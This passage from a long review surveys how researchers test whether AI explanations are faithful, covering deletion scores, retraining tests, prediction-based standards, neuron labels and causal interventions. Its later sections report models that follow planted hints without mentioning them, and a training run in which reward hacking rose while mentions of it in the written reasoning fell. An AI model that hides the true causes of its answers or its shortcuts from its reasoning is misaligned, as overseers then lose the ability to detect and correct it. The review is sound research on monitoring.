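The two rationale scores also disagree on these numbers. The applicant's total is 9.5 above the reference. The missed payment and the inquiries, the pair in the bank's notice, add 5.5 on their own, more than any other pair, so the notice has the best sufficiency. But setting that pair to its reference values removes only 5.5, while doing so for the missed payment and the short history removes 7, so the notice scores lower on comprehensiveness.

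Shanklin and colleagues do not recommend replacing the procedure with the effect of correcting each factor alone. Some penalties apply if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting one changes nothing, so a notice based on single corrections would mention neither. The case study supports their claim that a setting can justify some choices, but when factors interact, an auditor still has two defensible rankings and no rule for choosing between them. They also leave the other parts of the score, namely how to assess and combine the comparisons, for later work.

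### The case for faulty measurement

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness scores disagree because they define different quantities. Their evidence is that their reconstructions reproduce each score exactly. They reject the rival reading that the scores all measure one fact, how the model reached its output, and disagree because they measure it badly. The film review supports them, because every probability in it is exact and better measurement would not make sufficiency and comprehensiveness agree.

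The reply does not fully answer someone who ties faithfulness to the mechanism, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi do. Shanklin and colleagues consider only scores computed from the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs, so all of these scores measure accuracy by outputs. Someone who cares about the mechanism can accept everything in the table and still say that this is the wrong standard. On this view, the film-review model has a single mechanism, a one-word rationale is too small to describe it, and the two scores pick out different fragments of it. That description seems fair, but people who need a short rationale still face the same choice.

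The rival reading fits real models better, where much of the disagreement comes from crude ways of removing parts of the input. A photograph with most of its pixels painted over is unlike anything the network saw in training, so the output may change because the picture is unfamiliar rather than because information is missing. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant colour. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task was still in the pictures.

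In a study of breast MRI scans, the way patches were removed changed how far the best saliency maps beat a random order. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, removed patches in the order of importance given by various saliency maps and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence. A lower area means a better map. When they painted the patches black, using a value outside the range found in real scans, the best map scored 0.346 and a random order scored 0.355. When they instead cut the patches out of the network's internal computation, the best maps scored 0.336 and a random order scored 0.512.

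Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how one removes the patches. In their results, this dependence seems weaker at the top of the ranking, where the same two methods took the first two places, with similar scores, under all four ways of removing patches. How the patches were removed had a larger effect on whether the test could distinguish a saliency map from guesswork at all.

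### Retraining and its price

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They rank the pixels of every training and test picture with an explanation method, replace the top-ranked share with the average colour, and train five new networks from scratch on the altered pictures. If the method found the important pixels, the new networks should do badly.

ROAR worked as intended on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features carried information. Hooker and colleagues tested a deliberately terrible ranking that placed those 4 last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even as they removed uninformative features, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy did not change until they had removed all 12 uninformative features (75% of the total) and started on the informative ones.

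On photographs, plain gradients, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random choice of pixels. The only methods that did better were some of those that combine the maps from many noisy copies of a picture.

ROAR's drawback is that it tests a different model from the one the explanation describes, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the wolf classifier uses only the snow, although the animal's ears would have worked just as well. A faithful map marks the snow. When ROAR removes the snow and retrains, the new network learns to use the ears and accuracy stays high, so the faithful map gets a bad score.

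Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* that problems of this kind explain much of the startling result. ROAR in effect tests whether a method finds everything in the data that is relevant to the task, whereas an attribution is supposed to find what the model uses.

Cai and colleagues pay particular attention to negative scores. A classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so the classes compete. A patch of fur may be weak evidence for "wolf" but stronger evidence for "husky", in which case it lowers the probability of "wolf" and correctly gets a negative score. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so the fur stays in place and the new network learns from it. In one test, Cai and colleagues removed 90% of the features in order of the size of their scores, ignoring the sign. Accuracy was then 6% lower with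 Integrated Gradients than with random removal, which means Integrated Gradients did better than chance.

Their alternative keeps the top-ranked features, removes the rest, and fine-tunes only the last layer of the original model on the altered pictures. The layers that extract features from the picture stay the same, so the test still changes the model a little, but much less than retraining from random weights would. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, it runs about 100 times faster than full retraining.

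ROAD, one of the best-known methods that avoid retraining, fills in the deleted pixels with estimated values. It was introduced in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), that work showed that the shape of the deleted region can reveal the class. For example, a network can learn that a bird-shaped hole means "bird". ROAD still has problems of its own. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias, related to blurriness, in both ROAR and ROAD.

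### Testing the tests

Psychologists have long had methods for checking whether a questionnaire gives consistent results. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied these methods to faithfulness scores. Using one small image classifier and 10,000 pictures, they scored four saliency methods and an edge detector whose output doesn't depend on the classifier.

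They began with whether a score ranks the methods in the same order from one picture to the next. The standard measure is Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement between rankings and *D*ₑ the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means the same order every time, and 0 means that the order is random. Psychologists often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value that Tomsett and colleagues found was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 when they left out the edge detector, which the scores had ranked more consistently than the real methods.

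When alpha is low, a method's average score is a poor guide to the quality of its explanation for the next picture a user looks at. The score can still be correct, because one method may really be better for frogs and another for ships.

Tomsett and colleagues then compared the scores with each other. They computed AOPC once by removing the most relevant pixels first, which resembles comprehensiveness, and once by removing the least relevant first, which resembles sufficiency. SHAP and gradient × input led the first ranking, but gradient × input came last in the second, where the edge detector was among the best.

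The film review shows that we should expect some reversal, but a good result for an edge detector is a sign that something has gone wrong. Tomsett and colleagues attribute that result partly to painting over parts of the image with an average colour. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and painting over those areas destroys little information. Painting along an edge changes its contrast but leaves the edge visible.

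Tomsett and colleagues also changed only the colour that AOPC uses to cover pixels, from the average colour to random ones. Across pictures, the two versions' scores had correlations of only 0.57 to 0.77, depending on the saliency method, and the two versions ranked the methods differently. Tomsett and colleagues stress that they studied one model and one task, so the results show only that such scores can be unreliable.

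The disagreement over paint is the clearest case for the rival reading, because no user of an explanation wants to know what the network would do if someone painted the picture grey. The choice between sufficiency and comprehensiveness is different, because people do want to know both whether a word was enough to produce the output and whether the output needed it. Shanklin and colleagues allow for this kind of boundary and note that the choice of what replaces a removed feature can fall on either side, depending on the setting. In the credit notices, the replacement is an approved applicant, and choosing that applicant is part of deciding what the notice should explain.

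Shanklin and colleagues cite researchers who doubt whether faithfulness is "a sensible design goal" for graph neural networks at all. The evidence from images does not support so broad a doubt. A better removal method made the breast-scan test much more informative, which would be surprising if there were nothing to measure.

### How researchers evaluate explanations in practice

For a long time, many researchers used no score. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable, and one in five included a study with users.

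That second share may be higher than the share for the field as a whole. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched the literature more widely and found that 0.7% of papers in the last decade tested their explanations on people. The figure concerns usefulness to people, not faithfulness.

*Unifying VXAI* reviewed 1,459 papers and found 362 that proposed ways to evaluate explanations without human subjects, more than 400 measures in total. The review sorts these into 41 groups, 18 of which directly target faithfulness. The largest group, with 119 papers, uses data for which researchers believe they know the right explanation. The next largest faithfulness group, with 75 papers, contains deletion scores like those above. Eight of the 41 groups contain only one paper each.

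Few of the measures come with a threshold for a good score. A developer whose rationale has a sufficiency of 0.4 can compare it with another rationale, but has no agreed way to tell whether it is faithful enough to show a judge or a doctor.

The popular scores still don't agree much better than they did in 2019. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) compared how saliency methods rank under ROAR, ROAD and two other scores that delete or restore pixels step by step, and found that the rankings usually differ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* advises researchers to use several dissimilar scores and report where they disagree. This is sensible, since a disagreement may reveal that two words play different roles, as in the film review. But if researchers report five scores without saying what each one tests, readers can easily pick the one they like.

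The gap is widest for explanations in plain language, the kind most chatbot users see. *Unifying VXAI* records use on them for only 2 of its 41 groups, although according to the review, researchers could adapt 15 more. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail tests of faithfulness to language models' explanations of their answers to about 310 common-sense questions. Averaged over four models, the tests disagreed on 48% of the explanations, about as often as two coin flips would.

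## Is it enough that an explanation predicts what the model does?

Deletion scores only work for explanations that pick out parts of the input. If a chatbot writes that it refused a loan "because the debt is too high for this income", it isn't obvious which words a tester should delete. But if the explanation is true, the model should be more willing to approve a similar applicant with less debt, and anyone who can run the model can check whether it is.

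*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* turns this into a general standard by counting an explanation as faithful if it lets someone predict what the model will do on "related inputs". The standard applies to explanations of any form and requires neither access to the model's internals nor an annotator who knows the right explanation. A convincing but false explanation fails if it leads to wrong predictions. The standard also measures what people usually want from an explanation, since a refused applicant wants to know what would change the decision and a developer wants to know where the model will fail next. Someone who objects that an explanation could pass every such test and still be false has to say what difference the falsehood would make.

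### Testing self-explanations by prediction

The paper tests the explanations that language models write of their own answers:

1. A model reads a question, such as whether a patient described in a few sentences has heart disease. It gives an answer and an explanation.
2. The researchers choose another case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, for example the patient's age and cholesterol.
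3. A different model, the predictor, reads the original question, the answer and the new case, and predicts how the first model will answer the new case. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new case, and the researchers check both predictions.

If *A*₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and *A*₁ its accuracy with them, the score is

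normalised gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀).

Suppose explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%. That is 6 of the 20 points available, so the normalised gain is 0.3. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations mislead the predictor.

How well an explanation predicts the model's answer to a new case depends partly on which case is chosen. In an example from earlier work by Chen and colleagues, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The predictor then has to guess the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even if the explanation is entirely faithful, that answer also depends on the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight. Cases that differ in only one or two features mostly avoid this problem.

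The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on topics including medical diagnoses, income, employees who might resign and moral dilemmas. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families and averaged the results over five predictors. Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. The average gain was 6% on the moral dilemmas and 43% on a diabetes dataset.

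Some of the remaining errors come from the model's inconsistency rather than from the explanations, because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always predicted the model's most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of 78%. The measured gain was 36%, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

Depending on the model, roughly 5% to 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the new case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight ahead, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued, and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, so the principle it had given did not determine its choice.

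### Does a model know something about itself that others don't?

An explanation might improve predictions without describing the model that wrote it, because any sensible remark about heart disease could help a predictor. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* concludes that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves.

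The difference is consistent but small. For the Claude models, the gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with other models' explanations. In all five families, other models' explanations produced nearly nine-tenths of the gain or more. A model with no access to the computation it was explaining could therefore provide most of what made the explanations useful. The rest might come from a model reading its own computation, but it might also come from the model's settled views about which symptoms matter, which would influence both its answers and its explanations.

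Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for privileged access in another way and found none. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They trained each on data about itself and, separately, on the same kind of data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. This doesn't strictly contradict the earlier result, which concerned explanations by models without such training, but it suggests that any advantage of self-knowledge is small enough to disappear when another model has good evidence.

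The main experiment by Karvonen and colleagues studies behaviour that nobody planted. An automated investigator looks through a model's responses for something unexpected, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour recurs. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30. Apparently the names "max" and "min" had caused the error.

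A predictor then read the original transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations: sparse autoencoders, NLAs, or activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about an activation. Predictors did no better with any of these tools than with the transcript alone, whichever company's model made the predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The NLA's text explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

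This is a serious negative result for tools that people use to explain behaviour, though it has limits. Karvonen and colleagues let the predictors read activations but not change them, since changing them would come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. Nobody knows how well a perfect tool could do under that restriction. The predictor may also ignore the explanation, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns can happen when the predictor is a language model. A gain of zero could therefore mean that the explanation had no useful information or that the predictor didn't use it. Karvonen and colleagues have some evidence that their predictors did use what the tools gave them, because the tools changed the predictions, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

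The form of an explanation also affects how much it helps predictors. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same design, with and without an explanation, to compare models' own accounts with feature attributions put into words. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports that the models' own accounts have helped predictors substantially more in such comparisons.

### Same predictions, different reasoning

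We need a further assumption to infer how a model reasons from how well someone can predict its behavior. Jacovi and Goldberg call it the model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They found that many published tests rely on this assumption, and they left others to evaluate it.

One half of the assumption is fairly safe, namely that two models that reason in exactly the same way give the same outputs. So if a surrogate gives a different decision from the original, it can't be reasoning as the original does. Researchers rely on this when they reject a surrogate for poor agreement, and also in forward simulation, where people try to work out the model's output from only an input and an explanation.

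The other half is false, as the parity network shows. If the network compares last digits, a predictor told that the network adds will still get all 10,000 outputs right, so a false explanation has a normalised gain of 1.

The assumption can also lead us to reject a true explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg use it to derive the rule that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations of models that make the same decisions. A method that correctly described two parity networks, one that adds and one that compares, would break this rule.

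The false explanation correctly predicts the outputs for numbers up to 99, but it could fail on larger numbers. A network that adds might fail on 300 and 45 because it has never had to represent a total above 198, whereas a network that looks only at last digits might still answer correctly. The explanation also wrongly predicts what would happen if someone changed an internal state. A defender of the prediction standard could therefore widen the "related inputs" to include unusual inputs and internal changes. That is sensible, but the test would lose the appeal of needing only ordinary inputs and outputs.

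Two explanations of a large model are rarely as evenly matched as these. Most false explanations will make a wrong prediction if the test cases are varied enough, as GPT-5.2's principle did. Successful predictions therefore favor an explanation only over rivals that would have predicted something else.

### When attributions do no better than guessing

Many people use feature attributions to make predictions that they don't test. In a study of clinical trials, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such inferences can fail to improve on random guessing.

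Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, two properties many researchers consider desirable. A method is complete if a case's scores add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output on a set of baseline cases. A method is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's contribution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

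Two imaginary lending models that use only income show the problem. They give these approval scores:

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| £0 (the baseline) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| £29,000 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| £30,000 (the applicant) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| £31,000 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Since income is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to be 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 for both models. An applicant might take the positive number to mean that a higher income would raise the score. That is true for model A, but for model B a higher income would lower the score.

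Bilodeau and colleagues show that this can happen with any number of features. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution for the feature in question, they construct a model that has both. They keep the function the same near the applicant and change it further away until the attribution reaches the chosen value. The attribution therefore places no limit on what the model does near the applicant.

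They state the result in terms of a user who looks at the attribution and decides between two hypotheses, for example that a feature matters locally and that it does not. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the effect when it exists, and specificity the probability of not reporting one when it doesn't. If each is measured on the model where the user does worst, then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

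Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 without looking at the model.

The theorem assumes a class of models flexible enough to vary in this way, which includes neural networks of reasonable size but not linear models. It also assumes that the baseline cases lie outside the neighbourhood of interest, as they nearly always do. Because it is a worst-case result, it does not show how often SHAP misleads people about the networks they actually use.

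Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on standard datasets of tables and images. They trained ten networks on each, took 20 examples, and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They then compared the real effects with what the attributions suggested. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was especially sensitive to that feature. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an input, could do better on simple tables. On images, all the methods were comparable to guessing.

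Gradients have an advantage for very small changes because that is what they measure, but Günther and colleagues proved that gradients may provide no information about other inputs.

The paper advises deciding exactly what to find out, then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs and observing the results. For the applicant, that means submitting £31,000. Karvonen and colleagues note that anyone with access to the model could likewise run the edit in their test instead of predicting its effect. They value the test as a proxy for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised an evaluation without mentioning it. If a tool fails on questions with known answers, there is no good reason yet to trust it on these.

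### Predicting a neuron's activity

The parity problem arises because a model's outputs reveal too little about what happens inside it, so one response is to require an explanation to predict internal states as well. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2023 for all 307,200 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4 read five excerpts of text on which a neuron was most active and wrote a label for it. Given only the label and new text, GPT-4 then predicted how active the neuron would be on each token. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity, where 1 is a perfect match up to scale and 0 means no linear relation. Only about 1,000 neurons, or one in 300, got a label that scored 0.8 or more.

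The method became the standard way to score labels, including those for sparse autoencoder features, and *NeuronScope* (2026) uses the correlation to measure an explanation's faithfulness. The method is stricter than the common practice of showing raters only the inputs that activate a neuron most and asking whether the label fits, a test that "English words" would pass for almost any neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) sets out several alternatives in one framework. One is intersection over union, which divides the number of inputs where the concept is present and the neuron is active by the number where at least one of these is true, so a label that is too broad gets a low score.

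A label can predict a neuron's activity perfectly and still misidentify what the neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron is active on the first word after a full stop, and its label is "capitalised words that begin a sentence". In edited English that word is almost always capitalised, so the label scores close to 1. In text messages without capitals, the neuron is still active, but the label predicts no activity. Šekrst and Geld note that the OpenAI researchers acknowledged this weakness in their test. It can't distinguish a label for what a neuron does from a label for something correlated with it, so a label that scores well may fail when the text changes.

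Bills and colleagues compared their scores with a more compute-intensive check that set a neuron to particular values and measured the effect on the model's output. Based on this comparison, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes the correlation as a reasonable proxy for causal importance. Such a check can show that errors in a label's predictions affect the model's output. It can't distinguish "capitalised" from "after a full stop" on edited text, because both labels predict the same values there and would have the same effect.

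Even the correlation may have little to do with the label. If testers always cut their passages so that the most active word comes near the end, a rule that ignores the label and predicts high activity in the final words will score well. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) proposes treating a score as evidence about a label only if it beats the best rule that uses neither the label nor the text, and if that advantage vanishes when the tester swaps in a label that belongs to something else. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) adds that choices in the labelling and scoring procedure account for most of the variance in such scores, which makes it risky to compare figures from different laboratories. A label can also be accurate about something the model never learned, since labels for Heap and colleagues' random networks scored about as well as labels for trained ones.

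### What a chain of thought leaves out

An explanation can help predict much of what a model does and still omit a cause. To look for omissions, researchers introduce a cause they know about. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts, such as a suggested answer, and found that models changed their answers to match and then gave other reasons for them. If the answer changes back when the cue is removed, the cue influenced the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

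Reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, do better on this test but not well. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans gave models a subtle cue by putting a black square next to the correct option in several easy example questions, and then next to a possibly wrong option in the real question. Among cases where the model switched to the marked option, the best ordinary model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mentioned the square in 3%, and the reasoning models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Google mentioned it in 17%, 25% and 35%.

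Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports a larger study by Chen and colleagues. Later papers summarise its rates differently. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts them at less than 20%, while *Lie to Me* (2026) gives 39% for DeepSeek R1. It is probably a mistake to look for a single percentage, because the result depends on how and where the cue appears, as the title of *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) indicates.

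It also depends on which text one reads. *Lie to Me* compared the chain of thought with the answer that follows it:

| Model | Mentions the hint in its chain of thought | Mentions the hint in its answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

The paper describes this as suppression, but the hint may just be missing because answers are short and leave out most of the working. Either way, someone who sees only the answer cannot tell that the hint played a part.

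These results are compatible with the gains in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. An explanation can correctly indicate that a patient's age mattered, and so improve predictions about older and younger patients, while omitting a hint that mattered more. That paper objects to hint tests because newer models follow hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. Success with hints may also be weak evidence about causes that nobody planted. Hase and Potts, in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), trained models to write reasoning that helps a predictor. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the improvement was 35 percentage points with planted hints but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

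A chain of thought may also omit nothing and still not be what produced the answer. Šekrst and Geld recount experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted errors, and the answer often stayed the same. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* argues that the role of the written steps depends on the difficulty of the task.

### Training on written reasoning

Training can weaken the link between what a model writes and what it does. In October 2026 Google reported on a run in which training acted directly on a model's written reasoning. Google was concerned about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score by taking shortcuts instead of doing the task properly.

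Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, the frequency of words associated with hacking fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the written reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the fall.

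A person who relied on the model's reasoning to find shortcuts would have missed about one in nine at the start of this run and more than one in three at the end. The falling number of mentions would have looked like progress. A prediction score from early in training would have been out of date by the end, so testers need to repeat the test after any training that could affect the explanations. They also need a way to detect the behaviour that doesn't depend on the model's own account. Google could use the solutions themselves.

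### People explaining themselves

Šekrst and Geld review psychologists' findings on a similar problem in people. In 1977 Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often lack direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When asked for reasons, they may draw on general beliefs about why someone would make such a choice. An outsider with the same beliefs could then give much the same explanation, just as other models' explanations could largely replace the language models' own. Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had compared individuals' reports with effects measured across groups, which can't show what any one person could access.

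Johansson and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their 2005 choice-blindness experiments. Participants chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and on some trials the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The experimenters could tell because they had recorded the original choice. Later work found that misleading feedback has more influence when a person's own evidence is weak, so such reports are not pure invention.

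Ericsson and Simon distinguished reports of what people are attending to during a task, such as the number they are carrying in a sum, from accounts of why they reached a decision, which require further inference. They considered the first kind much better data. Fox and colleagues reviewed 94 studies and found that simply thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on accuracy, but having to describe or explain one's thinking was associated with changes in performance.

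If models are like Ericsson and Simon's participants, a chain of thought should be better evidence than a justification the model writes afterwards. The hint tests partly support this, since models mention hints far more often in their reasoning than in their answers. But the analogy is imperfect, because nobody rewarded the participants for what they said aloud.

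## What do interventions on a model's internal states establish?

The choice-blindness experimenters could recognise a false explanation because they had swapped the photographs themselves. Researchers can similarly test a claim about what a network's internal state does by overwriting the state and checking whether the output changes as the claim implies. Šekrst and Geld stress that this test is separate from the explanation, so a wrong explanation can fail it. They write that researchers have verified claims about a network's inner workings this way for most of the field's short history.

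Millière and Buckner write that, on mainstream philosophical theories, an activation represents something only if it carries information about it, influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and could misrepresent it. Interventions can test the second condition, whereas probes address only the first.

### From Texas to California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out the state first and then its capital, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence. To find out, they went through four steps:

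1. They built a replacement model. They trained 30 million new units, called features, to reproduce what Haiku's neurons compute. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to a recognisable concept. For this prompt they kept Haiku's own attention patterns and added correction terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce.
2. They traced the path to the answer. After labelling the active features and grouping those with related meanings, they drew a graph of how the groups influenced one another. "Dallas" led to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together led to "say Austin".
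3. They suppressed each group in Haiku itself. Without the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features stayed much the same, and Haiku named other state capitals. Without the "say a capital" features, it named things that are not capitals.
4. They swapped the state. A prompt about Oakland showed them which features stood for California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento".

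The graph in the second step describes the replacement model and is only a hypothesis about Haiku, but the answer "Sacramento" came from Haiku. If the graph had been wrong about Haiku, the swap would probably have produced some other answer. Šekrst and Geld accept that this makes the check less dependent on the replacement model, but they say some dependence remains because the features the researchers manipulated still belong to the replacement.

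Some of the measurements in the third step are weaker evidence than they look. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so any effect on features before that layer agrees with the graph by construction. They call this part of the validation trivial and give most weight to the effects on Haiku's output.

The answer "Sacramento" shows that the swapped features influence the output in the way one would expect if they represented the state. It doesn't show that the model always reaches its answer through "Texas", and Lindsey and colleagues think a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operates alongside the two steps. It also doesn't show whether the "California" features combined with "capital", as the graph implies, or simply made the word "Sacramento" more likely. Putting the same features into a question about the state's largest city would help distinguish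 these possibilities.

To make the swap, Lindsey and colleagues pushed features to a negative multiple of their usual value rather than just switching them off, and they needed larger pushes to swap in places that are not US states. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas case therefore shows that an explanation of this kind can pass a real test, but it doesn't show how often such explanations would pass.

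### Copying a state from another input

Activation patching copies a state that the original model computes on one input into its run on another, so it needs no replacement model. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one component. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

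Ablation, an older method, disables a component and checks whether the model performs worse. Millière and Buckner explain that its results are hard to interpret when concepts are spread over many neurons and each neuron serves several concepts, because disabling one neuron disrupts several functions at once. Patching at least gives a component a value that the model produces, though perhaps never in combination with the rest of the network's current state.

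Patching shows where something happens but not what the network computes there. Causal abstraction adds an algorithm to test. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) explains the idea with a network that adds numbers. The researcher writes down an algorithm with an intermediate sum, proposes that a certain internal state of the network plays the part of that sum, and then makes the same swap in both. In the algorithm, the sum takes the value it would have on a second input, called the source. In the network, the matching state is copied from a run on the source. If the proposal is right, the two outputs agree. The usual score is

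interchange-intervention accuracy = swaps after which network and algorithm agree / all swaps tested.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that when the source is the same as the original input, a swap changes nothing and the score reduces to ordinary accuracy. Other swaps can reveal that a network gets the right answers in the wrong way. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that is correct on all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs but scores only 81.25%. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, each with 16 ordered pairs of inputs, and the network and the algorithm disagree after six of the resulting 32 swaps. Later work such as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses the score as a graded measure of faithfulness.

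In the parity example, suppose a researcher thinks the network adds the two numbers, and has found a state that seems to hold their total. The original input is 36 and 59, and the source input is 20 and 42. Replacing the total 95 with 62 changes the algorithm's output from "odd" to "even". Making the same replacement in the network's state should also change the network's output to "even" if the network uses that state, but leave it "odd" if it doesn't.

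A state that has no effect on the model's output would still score 50% over all possible swaps, because the original input and the source have the same correct answer half the time. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that the algorithm is half right.

Even a perfect score can be misleading. A network that compares digits must have a state near its output that records the answer itself. If the researcher mistakes this state for the total, every swap carries over the source's answer, as the adding algorithm predicts, and the score is 100%. Counting matching outputs won't reveal the mistake. The full theory would reject the match because it requires each setting of the state to correspond to one value of the total, and a state that records only "odd" cannot distinguish 95 from 97.

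The result therefore depends heavily on which states the researcher matches with which variables. *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, written by proponents of the method, concedes that researchers had to work out which matches to test and could miss a structure that was there. To address this, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which uses training to find a direction in the activation, often a mixture of many neurons, along which swaps change the model's output most nearly as the algorithm predicts. This search can find concepts that no single neuron represents, but it also makes a match easier to get. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which causal abstraction methods produced explanations even for random networks.

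### Scrambling everything else

An interchange test examines the states that the algorithm mentions. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* is stricter because it also tests the claim that no other states affect the model's behaviour. It treats a hypothesis as a list of activations that can be replaced without changing that behaviour, replaces them with activations from other inputs, and checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

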